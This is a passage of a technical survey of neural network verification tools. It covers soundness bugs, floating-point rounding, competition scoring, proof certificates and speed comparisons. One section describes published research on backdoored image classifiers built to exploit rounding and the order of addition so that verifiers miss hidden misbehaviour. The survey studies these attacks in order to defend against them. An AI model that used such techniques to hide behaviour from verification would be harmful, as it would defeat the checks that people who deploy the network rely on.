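Zhou and colleagues ran four verifiers with a limit of 100 seconds per instance. The table gives the number of wrong "holds" answers, calculated from their percentages and the number of hidden counterexamples in each network:

| Verifier | Average pooling (20 hidden) | Tanh (18 hidden) | Vision transformer (20 hidden) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| α,β-CROWN, neuron splitting | 10 | 0 | 0 |
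| α,β-CROWN, input splitting | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT, neuron splitting | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT, input splitting | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Marabou, 2023 version | 0 | 10 | 19 |
| Marabou, 2024 version | 0 | 0 | not supported |
| PyRAT | 0 | 0 | not supported |

The rates in the paper's appendix for two average-pooling networks do not match these counts, so the exact numbers in that column are uncertain, but the bug is not in doubt. An average-pooling layer replaces each small window of values with its mean. auto_LiRPA, the library that computes bounds for both α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT, treated these layers as if neighbouring windows never overlapped or left gaps. When they did, the library computed wrong bounds and gave no warning. Its developers fixed the error after receiving the test cases. The cause of Marabou's errors is still unknown, although its developers suspect the connection to Gurobi's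 quadratic-programming engine.

α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT agreed on wrong answers because they share the faulty library. Agreement between two verifiers is therefore weak evidence that an answer is correct if they compute their bounds with the same code.

No tool gave a wrong proof on the other 148 hidden counterexamples, most of which are in ordinary ReLU networks. However, a tool that runs out of time also avoids giving a wrong proof. PyRAT and the 2024 version of Marabou proved nothing on the average-pooling networks, even for the points without planted counterexamples, so the absence of wrong proofs there is only weak evidence that these tools are sound.

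A faulty layer rule can affect complete solvers too. MIPVerify, for example, first computes bounds to reduce the number of integer variables in its solver. A program that splits can also lose a region or attach the wrong constraint to one. Henriksen's correction to Neurify concerned a wrong constraint. Reluplex also splits neurons, so complete solvers can be at risk of splitting errors too.

The benchmark detects lost regions only when a verifier loses a large share of them, so a verifier with a serious bug could still pass. Zhou and colleagues modified α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT to discard a random share of new regions in every round. On four networks, the first wrong proof appeared only when that share reached 38% to 45%. This is probably because a verifier reports "holds" only once its list of regions is empty, and every split adds two. If the program loses a share p of them, about 2(1 −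 p) regions remain for each one it splits, so the list keeps growing unless p is close to a half or the bounds settle many regions. In a second test, the modified tools shrank their input and hidden-layer bounds, and the first wrong proof appeared at a reduction of 26% to 50%.

### Rounding errors

Even correct code can produce a wrong proof, because computers round. A 32-bit floating-point number keeps 24 binary digits, or about seven decimal ones, and the next such number after 1 is about 1.00000012. Consider

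```
f(x) = 1000 · (ReLU(x + 1) − 1),   x in [0.00000001, 0.00000002]
```

The exact output range is [0.00001, 0.00002]. In 32-bit arithmetic, both ends of the interval for x + 1 round to 1, so the computed output range is [0, 0]. A verifier would then wrongly conclude that the output is at most 0.000005, when every input in the box gives a larger output.

*Outward rounding* prevents this by rounding every lower bound down and every upper bound up. The interval for x + 1 becomes [1, 1.00000012], and the output range becomes roughly [0, 0.00012], which contains the true range. Wang and colleagues use a similar example to explain why ReluVal rounds both its numerical and its symbolic bounds outward. Symbolic bounds need extra care, because raising a coefficient raises the bound's value only where that input is positive. Outward rounding makes the bounds slightly wider, which may require more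 splits. Wang and colleagues found 32-bit numbers precise enough for ACAS Xu.

Rounding caused Reluplex to report false counterexamples to property 2 on networks 4-2 and 5-3, neither of which violates it. Reluplex reaches its solution through a long series of rounded updates, so the result may not satisfy the original equations. ReluVal and Neurify run the network on a candidate counterexample before they report a violation, which rules out most such errors. A complete solver can add the same check with almost no extra computation, but if the counterexample fails, the solver still has to decide whether the property holds.

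Outward rounding protects only the bounds that the verifier computes itself. Neurify also calls a linear-program solver, which rounds too and typically accepts a constraint that is violated by less than a small tolerance, so Neurify's proofs also depend on the solver's arithmetic. Complete solvers such as MIPVerify depend on this kind of arithmetic throughout, while ReluVal avoids it by never calling a solver.

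### Inputs and networks that deceive verifiers

An attacker can exploit these errors. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020), Jia and Rinard found inputs that contradict MIPVerify's claims of robustness, even for networks that were not designed to deceive a verifier. They also chose a network's structure and weights so that an incomplete verifier would give a wrong answer.

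Zombori and colleagues (2021) hid a *backdoor*, an unwanted behaviour that appears only under a chosen condition, in a neural network. The network's numbers cause calculation errors in the verifier's mixed-integer solver, and the attack exploits these errors.

Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, show that a verifier can be right about the exact network and still wrong about the program that runs it. Floating-point addition depends on the order of the terms. Above 16,777,216, or 2²⁴, 32-bit numbers can represent only even integers, so adding 1 to 16,777,216 changes nothing:

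```
1 + 1 + 16,777,216 − 16,777,216  =  2      (from left to right)
16,777,216 + 1 + 1 − 16,777,216  =  0      (from left to right)
```

Outward rounding doesn't help a verifier that adds the terms in the first order, because every step in that order is exact. The verifier proves that the sum is 2, while a computer that adds them in the second order gets 0. GPUs add many terms in parallel, and the order can depend on the hardware, the software library and the number of inputs processed together.

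Szász and colleagues built neurons from such sums and connected them to backdoors in an MNIST classifier. The classifier labels 98.11% of test images correctly in normal operation, but only 0.11% when a backdoor activates. One of these networks, running in PyTorch on a GPU, scored 0.11% when it processed images one at a time and 98.11% when it processed them in batches of ten.

They then gave the networks to eight verifiers. A "precision" backdoor activates when the network runs at a different precision from the verifier. Szász and colleagues say Jia and Rinard's attack also requires this mismatch. Three "order" backdoors depend on the order of addition. The last column shows the results for Zombori and colleagues' network.

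| Verifier | Precision | Order 1 | Order 2 | Order 3 | Zombori |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIPVerify | missed | found | missed | missed | missed |
| MN-BaB | missed | found | missed | missed | missed |
| β-CROWN, 64-bit | missed | found | missed | missed | found |
| GCP-CROWN | missed | found | missed | missed | found |
| DeepPoly | missed | found | found | missed | found |
| RefinePoly | missed | found | found | missed | missed |
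| DeepZ | missed | found | found | missed | found |
| RefineZono | missed | found | found | missed | solver error |

DeepPoly and DeepZ only propagate bounds, and both detected Zombori and colleagues' backdoor. RefinePoly adds a mixed-integer solver to DeepPoly and missed it. Errors in a solver thus affect complete solvers and the hybrids that call them. Every tool missed the precision and order 3 backdoors, whether it splits, calls a solver or does neither. Szász and colleagues attribute the successes on order 2 to luck, such as wider intervals that happened to include the second result.

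The order 3 backdoor never activated in any of the eight environments Szász and colleagues tried, so it shows a gap in the proofs rather than an observed failure. All of these backdoored networks contain additions whose only purpose is to detect the environment. Such networks matter most when a buyer verifies a network from a supplier it does not trust. In an ordinary network, changing the order of addition usually changes the output only slightly, but this can still alter a decision when two scores are nearly equal. Szász and colleagues cite work from 2025 that produced adversarial inputs merely by reordering operations.

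### Verifying the network as it runs

If the order of addition never varies, a verifier can follow it exactly. Szász and colleagues prove that interval arithmetic then gives valid bounds on the deployed program's output, provided it also accounts for the program's precision and rounding rules. However, the resulting proof about a network applies to only one configuration, and a new GPU or software library may invalidate it.

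If the order in which terms are added can vary, the verifier needs the smallest and largest results over all orders. Sorting the terms by size does not always find them, and Szász and colleagues suspect that the problem is NP-hard.

A cruder method is to add a safety margin. A standard result in numerical analysis limits the rounding error of a sum of n terms, in any order, to roughly

```
(n − 1) · u · (sum of the terms' absolute values)
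```

where u is 2⁻²⁴ for 32-bit numbers. In the example with four terms, the margin is about 6, so the verifier can only conclude that the result lies between −4 and 8. This includes the 0 that it missed before. For 50 terms of size 1, the margin is only about 0.00015. Margins grow as they pass through the layers, however, and the formula doesn't cover faster methods that use lower precision or rearrange the calculation in other ways. Jia and Rinard warned that users of accelerated software had few options for sound verification. Research on the problem continues, for example in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026), which concerns proofs based on a limit to how fast a network's output can change.

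### How the competition checks answers

Rounding also complicates checking counterexamples. Earlier editions of VNN-COMP accepted inputs that violated the constraints by up to a small tolerance, which can turn a true property into a false one. For example, the output of the |x| network never exceeds 1 on X = [−1, 1]. If the rules allow inputs up to 0.0001 outside the box, x = 1.00005 becomes a counterexample, so a proof of the property and a violation of it both count as correct.

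Ladner and colleagues describe stricter rules for 2026. The input must satisfy its constraints exactly, and the organisers compute the output with a fixed version of ONNX Runtime, a program for running networks. If the output breaks the property only when they allow a tolerance of 0.0001, the tool that reported the input still receives its points, but the organisers do not penalise other tools that answered "holds". ONNX Runtime also rounds, so the result in an extremely close case may still depend on the software.

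Because a wrong answer costs 15 times as much as a correct one earns, guessing pays only if the guess is right more than 15 times in 16. The 2026 count of penalties in the regular track combines wrong answers with missing or invalid counterexamples:

| Tool | Penalties | Where they occurred |
|---|---:|---|
| Agate | 955 | 17 benchmarks |
| NeuralSAT | 94 | safeNLP (86), SoundnessBench (8) |
| nnenum | 58 | safeNLP (54), three others (4) |
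| SuperSimple | 14 | SAT ReLU |
| ACT | 10 | Distribution shift (7), ACAS Xu (3) |
| SobolBox | 2 | cGAN |
| CORA | 1 | SAT ReLU |
| α,β-CROWN | 1 | SoundnessBench |

NeuralSAT solved 963 of the 1,080 safeNLP instances, but penalties reduced its score on that benchmark to zero. The score cannot fall below zero, so further errors on the benchmark would not lower it.

SAT ReLU and SoundnessBench are the most informative benchmarks here because their designers know some or all of the answers in advance. SAT ReLU encodes 50 logic formulas that have a solution and 50 that have none. In 2025, every SoundnessBench instance had a counterexample, so a developer who knew this could have answered "violated" every time, but would have earned points only for valid counterexamples. The 2026 version has 60 instances and mixes true and false properties. α,β-CROWN found 45 counterexamples and Vibecheck found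 39, so the planted counterexamples are no longer well hidden from the best tools. Zhou and colleagues anticipated this and recommended retraining the networks against stronger attacks as they appear.

A wrong "holds" is penalized only if someone finds a counterexample. In 2026, ACT reported "holds" on all 200 instances of the vision-transformer benchmark, where Marabou had given incorrect results in 2023. The next best tool, α,β-CROWN, proved 123. ACT received a full score, as would any program that always printed "holds". ACT's answers may be correct, but the benchmark's designers had removed the images on which a strong attack succeeded, and they warn that the benchmark may not reveal unsound tools.

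To guard against faulty bounds, ACT runs the network on sample inputs and checks whether the resulting values lie within the bounds it computed. This can expose a mistake like the one in auto_LiRPA, but it cannot show that the bounds are correct for inputs outside the sample.

### Proof certificates

A *proof certificate* is a record that lets a separate, simpler program check a "holds" answer. For branch and bound, it can list the splits and, for each final region, the numbers that produce a sufficient bound. For the branch of the poster's network where β = ⅓ proved a limit of 3.7, the certificate needs only that multiplier, and the checker repeats one short calculation. This check doesn't depend on how the verifier found ⅓ or whether its search had bugs. The checker must also confirm that the final regions cover the whole input box, which would expose any region the search lost. For a linear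 program with no solution, similar multipliers combine the constraints into a contradiction, so certificates can cover complete solvers too.

The main drawback of certificates is their size. In the clipping experiments on ACAS Xu, α,β-CROWN without clipping examined about 52,000 sub-problems per proof. A certificate must cover every region where such a search ends, and the checker must recompute each bound with exact fractions or outward rounding. Fewer splits make certificates shorter, but some true properties probably have no short proof.

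Zhou and colleagues note that proof-producing verifiers are each tied to one base verifier, so they cannot check the answers of most other tools. NeuralSAT's developers have since published a method for generating and checking proofs, and Ladner and colleagues name mandatory certificates for "holds" answers as a long-term goal of the competition. A certificate in exact arithmetic would still apply only to the network computed without rounding. It could prove that the sum in Szász and colleagues' example is 2, even though a GPU that adds the terms in another order would output 0.

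## Where the speed over complete solvers comes from

ReluVal was at least as fast as Reluplex on every ACAS Xu property, but the speed-up ranged from almost nothing to more than 20,000-fold. Cheap bounds, good splits, extra processor cores and early counterexamples could each explain part of it. An identity that holds for any tool that divides a problem into cases helps to separate them:

```
total time = number of sub-problems × time for each ÷ number handled at once
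```

A sub-problem is one box or one combination of neuron states, and the last two quantities are averages over the whole run. The identity also applies to complete solvers, because Reluplex and mixed-integer solvers split on neurons too. If the property is false, any of these tools can stop at the first counterexample.

Fast-Lin never splits, so it handles only one sub-problem for each radius it tests. This makes it fast, but it cannot continue when its bounds are too loose for a proof.

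### The cost of one sub-problem

We can estimate the cost of one box from the size of an ACAS Xu network. With 5 inputs, six hidden layers of 50 neurons and 5 outputs, it has

```
5·50 + 5·(50·50) + 50·5 = 13,000 weights
```

ReluVal's two equations for each neuron have 12 coefficients in total, so each weight requires 12 multiply-adds. The first layer needs none, since its equations are its weights. Bounding a box takes 12,750 · 12 = 153,000 multiply-adds for the weights in the remaining layers. To choose a cut, ReluVal also computes a lower and an upper slope for each of the five outputs, which adds ten multiply-adds per weight, or 130,000 in total. A processor core that does a billion multiply-adds per second needs about 0.3 milliseconds for both steps.

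A linear program for the same network has 305 equations and 610 variables: the inputs, the outputs, and two values for each of the 300 ReLUs. The simplex algorithm moves from one candidate solution to the next in steps called pivots, and a pivot on a table without zeros rewrites about 305 · 305 ≈ 93,000 entries. Three pivots take about as much computation as everything ReluVal does for one box, and solving the program from scratch can take hundreds. After a split, a solver can skip many of these pivots by starting from its previous solution, but it still has to solve the program again at every step of the search.

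In *A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*, Bunel, Turkaslan and colleagues (2017) described Reluplex and similar solvers as forms of branch and bound and measured their time per sub-problem on 20 ACAS Xu properties. They also tested Planet, which assigns neuron states one by one and checks each partial assignment with a linear program, and MIPplanet, which passes the whole problem to the mixed-integer solver Gurobi. Of their own three methods, BaB halves the widest input interval, BaBSB compares all possible input cuts using quick bounds, and reluBaB splits neurons.

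The last two columns below combine their measurements with the estimate of 0.3 milliseconds per box for ReluVal, which was not part of their test:

| Method | Splits | Seconds per sub-problem | Boxes ReluVal could process in that time | Extra levels of search |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Planet | Neurons | 0.0015 | 5 | 2 |
| MIPplanet | Neurons | 0.017 | 57 | 6 |
| Reluplex | Neurons | 0.30 | 1,000 | 10 |
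| reluBaB | Neurons | 1.69 | 5,600 | 12 |
| BaBSB | Inputs | 1.81 | 6,000 | 13 |
| BaB | Inputs | 2.11 | 7,000 | 13 |

On one core, ReluVal could therefore examine about 1,000 times as many sub-problems as Reluplex in the same time. The number of boxes can double with each level, so this allows a search about ten levels deeper. Running ReluVal on eight cores and Reluplex on one would add three more levels. The estimate could be off by a factor of several because it ignores memory access and outward rounding.

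Proof certificates give some idea of how many sub-problems splitting methods need in practice. *Marabou 2.0* (Wu, Isac and colleagues, 2024) reports that Marabou produced certificates for 113 of 180 ACAS Xu instances, with about 1.46 million final cases in total, or 13,000 per proof. α,β-CROWN without clipping examined about 52,000 sub-problems per proof. About half the sub-problems in a binary search are final, so this is roughly 26,000 final boxes, or twice Marabou's number.

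The comparison favours Marabou because it completed fewer of the hard instances. ReluVal has looser bounds than α,β-CROWN and needs more boxes. Even so, its proof on one instance of property 1 used 621,592 boxes, only about 48 times Marabou's average. On networks with five inputs, splitting methods seem to use only a small fraction of the boxes they could process, since their bounds are fast to compute.

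### Fewer sub-problems at a higher cost

BaBSB took the opposite approach to ReluVal and also beat Reluplex. It spent six times as long as Reluplex on each sub-problem, but on 188 ACAS Xu properties it matched Reluplex's 79% success rate in about a hundredth of the time. With an hour per property, half of what Reluplex had, BaBSB solved 98%. Every tool ran on a single core, so total time is the number of sub-problems multiplied by the average time spent on each. This implies that BaBSB needed several hundred times fewer sub-problems.

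Bunel and colleagues' other methods help explain this reduction. Planet and reluBaB both split neurons and use the same triangle relaxation, but Planet computes the bounds on hidden neurons once and reluBaB recomputes them after every split. Recomputing the bounds made reluBaB much faster overall, even though it requires up to 600 linear programs per sub-problem, one each for the minimum and maximum of every hidden neuron. At 1.69 seconds per sub-problem, each linear program takes about 3 milliseconds.

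The choice of which input to split also mattered. BaBSB differs from BaB only in how it makes this choice, and it examined about a tenth as many sub-problems. Switching from neuron splits to input splits made little difference by itself. It helped mainly by allowing the quick bounds that BaBSB uses to compare possible splits.

Part of the gap also comes from Reluplex's own bounds, which are surprisingly loose. For an unstable neuron with value z before the ReLU and a after it, the two relaxations are

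```
Reluplex:   a ≥ 0,   a ≥ z,   a ≤ u
Planet:     a ≥ 0,   a ≥ z,   a ≤ u·(z − l)/(u − l)
```

On the |x| network with X = [−1, 1], Reluplex's relaxation allows both neurons to output 1 at x = 0, so it is no better than interval arithmetic. Planet's upper line is the same as Neurify's and gives the exact maximum of 1. A complete solver represents every ReLU exactly only after it has fixed the state of each one. Until then, its relaxation determines how many splits it needs, as in ReluVal or Neurify.

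Recomputing all the bounds stops being worthwhile on larger networks. *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*, the longer follow-up to *A Unified View*, tests the methods on an MNIST network with 1,226 ReLUs, where one linear program takes about 0.17 seconds to solve. Computing a lower and an upper bound for every hidden neuron could take 2,452 of these programs, or about seven minutes for a single sub-problem. reluBaB solved none of a set of easy properties within a limit of 100 seconds.

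BaBSR, introduced in the same paper, instead estimates the benefit of every possible neuron split in one backward pass and uses a linear program only for the final bound. It beat MIPplanet on most properties for this network, although MIPplanet was slightly better on the hardest ones. On a network with 4,804 ReLUs, BaBSR was better throughout. The paper suggests that BaBSR's estimates become less accurate after many splits. On the larger network, where one linear program takes more than five seconds, the search probably ended before it had made that many splits.

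### Cores, GPUs and rental prices

How many sub-problems a tool can handle at once depends on the hardware, so a fair comparison has to fix either the number of cores or the cost. *Automated machine learning for neural network verification* (König, 2025), a Leiden University study, fixes both. It compares eight complete verifiers on 79 image classifiers, with 100 images for each classifier. The five CPU tools each had one core, 3 gigabytes of memory and an hour per case. The three GPU tools also had an hour per case.

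The main comparison allows each pixel to change by 0.012 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about three grey levels. On the 2,500 MNIST cases with ordinary ReLU networks, VeriNet solved 1,799 and nnenum 1,754, while Marabou solved 1,001. The splitting methods thus kept their lead when every CPU tool had the same number of cores. Neurify solved only 871, but another 1,000 of its cases ended in errors, mostly because it could not read the input format.

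α,β-CROWN solved 2,247 of these cases on a GPU. A comparable machine with a GPU costs 46.9 times as much to rent as one suitable for the CPU tools, so König also cut the GPU tools' time limit by this factor, to about 77 seconds. α,β-CROWN still solved 2,245 cases. Its lead over VeriNet therefore survived a comparison at equal cost, although prices vary and König describes the calculation as illustrative.

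The remaining 59 minutes produced only two more answers. If each extra level of a search doubles the number of sub-problems, 47 times as much time allows fewer than six extra levels, and many of the unsolved cases probably need far more than that.

### What early stopping contributes

Stopping at a counterexample saves more work when violations are common. Suppose a complete search would end with M regions, k of which contain a violation that the tool would find on reaching them. If it visits the regions in random order, it examines on average

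```
(M + 1) / (k + 1)   regions before it stops
```

With 999 regions and nine violations, a search that stops at the first violation examines 100 regions on average, about a tenth as many as a complete search. With one violation, it examines about half of them on average, and if the property is true, it examines them all. If an attack succeeds before the search begins, the verifier doesn't need to examine any regions, so the saving can be far larger than this formula gives.

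König's results show how much the choice of properties affects a comparison. These are the numbers of cases that the CPU tools solved, and how many of the answers were proofs:

| Tool | MNIST: solved | MNIST: proofs | CIFAR-10: solved | CIFAR-10: proofs |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| VeriNet | 1,799 | 1,675 | 841 | 20 |
| nnenum | 1,754 | 1,686 | 76 | 26 |
| Marabou | 1,001 | 995 | 400 | 6 |
| Neurify | 871 | 748 | 915 | 20 |
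| BaBSB | 358 | 161 | 307 | 0 |

Neurify solved the most CIFAR-10 cases, but 895 of its 915 answers were violations. nnenum solved the fewest cases but proved 26 properties, the most of any tool. All five tools combined also proved only those 26, so no other CPU tool proved a property that nnenum missed. Ranking the tools by solved cases here mainly reflects how well they find counterexamples, which may not require a complete search.

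Compatibility also affects these totals. Each CPU tool returned an error on at least 1,400 of the 2,500 CIFAR-10 cases, mostly because it did not support the network's structure. Most of nnenum's remaining failures came from exceeding the memory limit.

### When splitting loses its advantage

The number of inputs matters so much because the search is limited to ten extra levels. Ten levels are enough to halve each of the five ACAS Xu inputs twice, but in an image with 784 pixels they can halve only ten pixels, which barely changes the bounds.

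Each box also takes more computation, because the symbolic equations have 1,570 coefficients per neuron instead of 12. On ReluVal's MNIST network, with two layers of 512 neurons, one pass takes about 420 million multiply-adds, or 0.4 seconds at the same speed as before. CROWN's backward pass avoids this extra computation for the final bound, but it doesn't make the cuts more effective. BaBSB has a similar problem, since it would have to compare 1,568 half-boxes before each cut, and it solved far fewer of the easy properties on the 1,226-ReLU network than MIPplanet did.

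Properties that hold by a thin margin can use up the allowance even with five inputs. With even cutting, a property with half the margin needs twice as many parts per input, which multiplies the number of boxes by 2^d for d inputs:

```
half the margin:      2⁵  =    32 times as many boxes
a quarter of it:      2¹⁰ = 1,024 times as many boxes
```

For ACAS Xu, reducing the margin to a quarter of its size can therefore cancel the whole speed advantage over Reluplex. This is a worst case for splitting the input space evenly, and a good search will do better.

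Complete solvers also slow down when the margin is thin. Bunel and colleagues varied the margin, the number of inputs and the width of a set of small networks, and all the methods showed broadly similar trends. But a complete solver has a finite number of neuron states to examine, while repeatedly halving the input space may never prove a property with no margin.

Solvers can also be faster on small networks. Bunel and colleagues tested 500 properties of a network that predicts whether two vehicles will collide. It has six inputs and two hidden layers, with 40 and 19 neurons. Many of the properties lie very close to the boundary between true and false, because they come from a binary search for the distance at which the prediction changes. Planet, Reluplex and MIPplanet were all extremely fast on them. With so few neurons, linear programs are quick to solve and the number of possible states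 is limited.

Methods that split inputs thus don't always win when a network has few inputs. *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* adds another set of small networks, called TwinStream, with 5 to 25 inputs and strongly correlated neurons within each layer. Every property tested on them is true. MIPplanet performed best, and the two methods that split inputs performed worst. Methods that split neurons did better, but BaBSR performed poorly because it scores each neuron as if fixing it would leave the others in that layer unchanged.

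Loose bounds have a similar effect on image networks. König repeated the comparison with nine limits on the change to each pixel, from about 1 to 10 grey levels. Marabou performed poorly at small limits on MNIST but became competitive with the best CPU tools at large ones. Over all nine limits, it solved 784 cases that no other CPU tool solved, compared with 411 for VeriNet and 288 for nnenum. Larger changes make more neurons unstable, which probably hurts tools that rely on quick bounds more than it hurts Marabou. On CIFAR-10, however, the limit barely affected how the tools performed relative to each other.

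Even a slower tool can therefore be worth running. König estimates that dividing an hour between Neurify and VeriNet would solve 963 of the CIFAR-10 cases, compared with 915 for Neurify alone. Similarly, in König's analysis of the 2022 competition, α,β-CROWN solved 312 instances on convolutional and residual networks and Marabou solved only 122, but Marabou solved 36 that no other tool did, compared with 15 for α,β-CROWN.

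### Was the early comparison fair?

The early speed-ups may be partly due to comparing carefully written parallel C code with a research prototype. Extra cores could account for most of ReluVal's 8.5-fold advantage in total time, but not for speed-ups of a thousandfold or more on single properties.

The results for BaBSB are harder to explain this way. Bunel and colleagues wrote it in Python and ran it on one core, while Reluplex was a C++ program. BaBSB did have the advantage of using the commercial solver Gurobi for its linear programs, and Reluplex used the free solver GLPK. But a faster solver reduces the time per sub-problem, and BaBSB took longer on each one than Reluplex did. It was faster overall because it needed fewer sub-problems, and that number doesn't depend on programming language or processor speed.

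Liu and colleagues compared running times and the tightness of bounds after rewriting the methods in one language, Julia. This removes some differences in implementation, but they wrote the code for teaching and simplified several methods. Their version of Reluplex splits a neuron as soon as its two values disagree, without first trying to repair them. Their version of Planet looks for contradictions only after assigning every neuron a state, while the original rejects impossible combinations much earlier. The running times are therefore weak evidence of how fast the original tools are. The comparison of bounds is more reliable, because a formula gives the same bound however efficiently someone codes it.

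The distinction between solvers and splitting methods has also become less clear. A mixed-integer solver needs good bounds before it starts, because they appear in its description of each unstable ReLU:

```
a ≥ 0,   a ≥ z,   a ≤ u·δ,   a ≤ z − l·(1 − δ),   δ = 0 or 1
```

If δ = 0, the constraints force a to be 0, and if δ = 1, they force a to equal z. The solver begins by allowing any δ between 0 and 1. The largest possible a then occurs where the two upper limits meet, at δ = (z − l)/(u − l), which gives

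```
a ≤ u·(z − l)/(u − l)
```

This is the same upper line as in Planet's relaxation. If a neuron's input z is known to lie between −1 and 1, the line allows an output of at most ½ at z = 0, but with bounds of −10 and 10 it allows up to 5. Tight bounds from a quick pass through the network can therefore save a mixed-integer solver many splits. They can also show that a neuron is stable and so needs no δ.

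Marabou has moved in the same direction. The first version reimplemented Reluplex, but the version Wu and colleagues describe runs CROWN-style bound propagation by default every time the search reaches a new state, and passes any tighter bounds to the solver. When Marabou divides a problem between several cores, by default it splits inputs if there are ten or fewer and neurons otherwise. An optional mode computes bounds and then gives the whole problem to Gurobi.

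Wu and colleagues compared version 2.0 with an early version on 745 instances, using one core for each. The new version was at least twice as fast on 428 instances and at least ten times as fast on 263. Median peak memory fell from 604 to 57 megabytes.

These gains don't measure the value of bound propagation, because the early version already used symbolic bounds and other changes contributed. For example, Marabou now represents a split by changing a variable's bounds instead of adding an equation, which more than halved the simplex engine's running time. It also replaced Reluplex's repairs with a procedure that minimises the total violation of the ReLU constraints and uses the result to choose the next split. In the 2023 competition, Marabou came second overall and first among CPU tools, although the organisers later judged some of its proofs unsound.

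Some splitting methods also use solvers. For example, α,β-CROWN calls a mixed-integer solver on smaller networks. Current tools therefore differ more in how much other work they do before calling a solver than in whether they use one.

### The methods side by side

The entries under "Complete" assume a ReLU network, exact arithmetic and unlimited time.

| Method | What it splits | How it computes bounds | Source of test points | Complete | Works best on |
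|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reluplex | Neurons | Simplex with a loose relaxation | Solutions it repairs during the search | Yes | Small networks with few unstable neurons |
| MIPVerify | Neurons, through whole-number variables | Quick bounds, then linear programs | The solver's solutions | Yes | Small networks, probably including those with correlated neurons |
| Marabou 2.0 | Neurons, or up to ten inputs in parallel mode | CROWN-style bounds and linear programs | Solutions that minimise ReLU violations | Yes | Proofs that quick bounds leave undecided |
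| Fast-Lin | Nothing | Parallel lines | None | No | Quick certified radii for small changes |
| ReluVal | Inputs | Symbolic intervals, with constants for unstable neurons | Centres of boxes | Only for properties with some margin | Networks with about five inputs |
| Neurify | Neurons, or inputs on ACAS Xu | Sloping lines and linear programs | The solver's candidates | In principle, but not the released program on convolutional networks | Image networks with small changes |
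| nnenum | Neurons | Star sets and zonotopes | Concrete runs and unsafe pieces | Yes | Small networks, including properties with thin margins |
| VeriNet | Neurons | Sloping lines with separate errors, and linear programs | The solver's candidates, followed by a gradient attack | Yes | Image networks, especially false properties |
| α,β-CROWN | Inputs or neurons | Optimised slopes and multipliers on a GPU | A gradient attack before the search | Yes, when it splits neurons | The widest range of networks, given a GPU |
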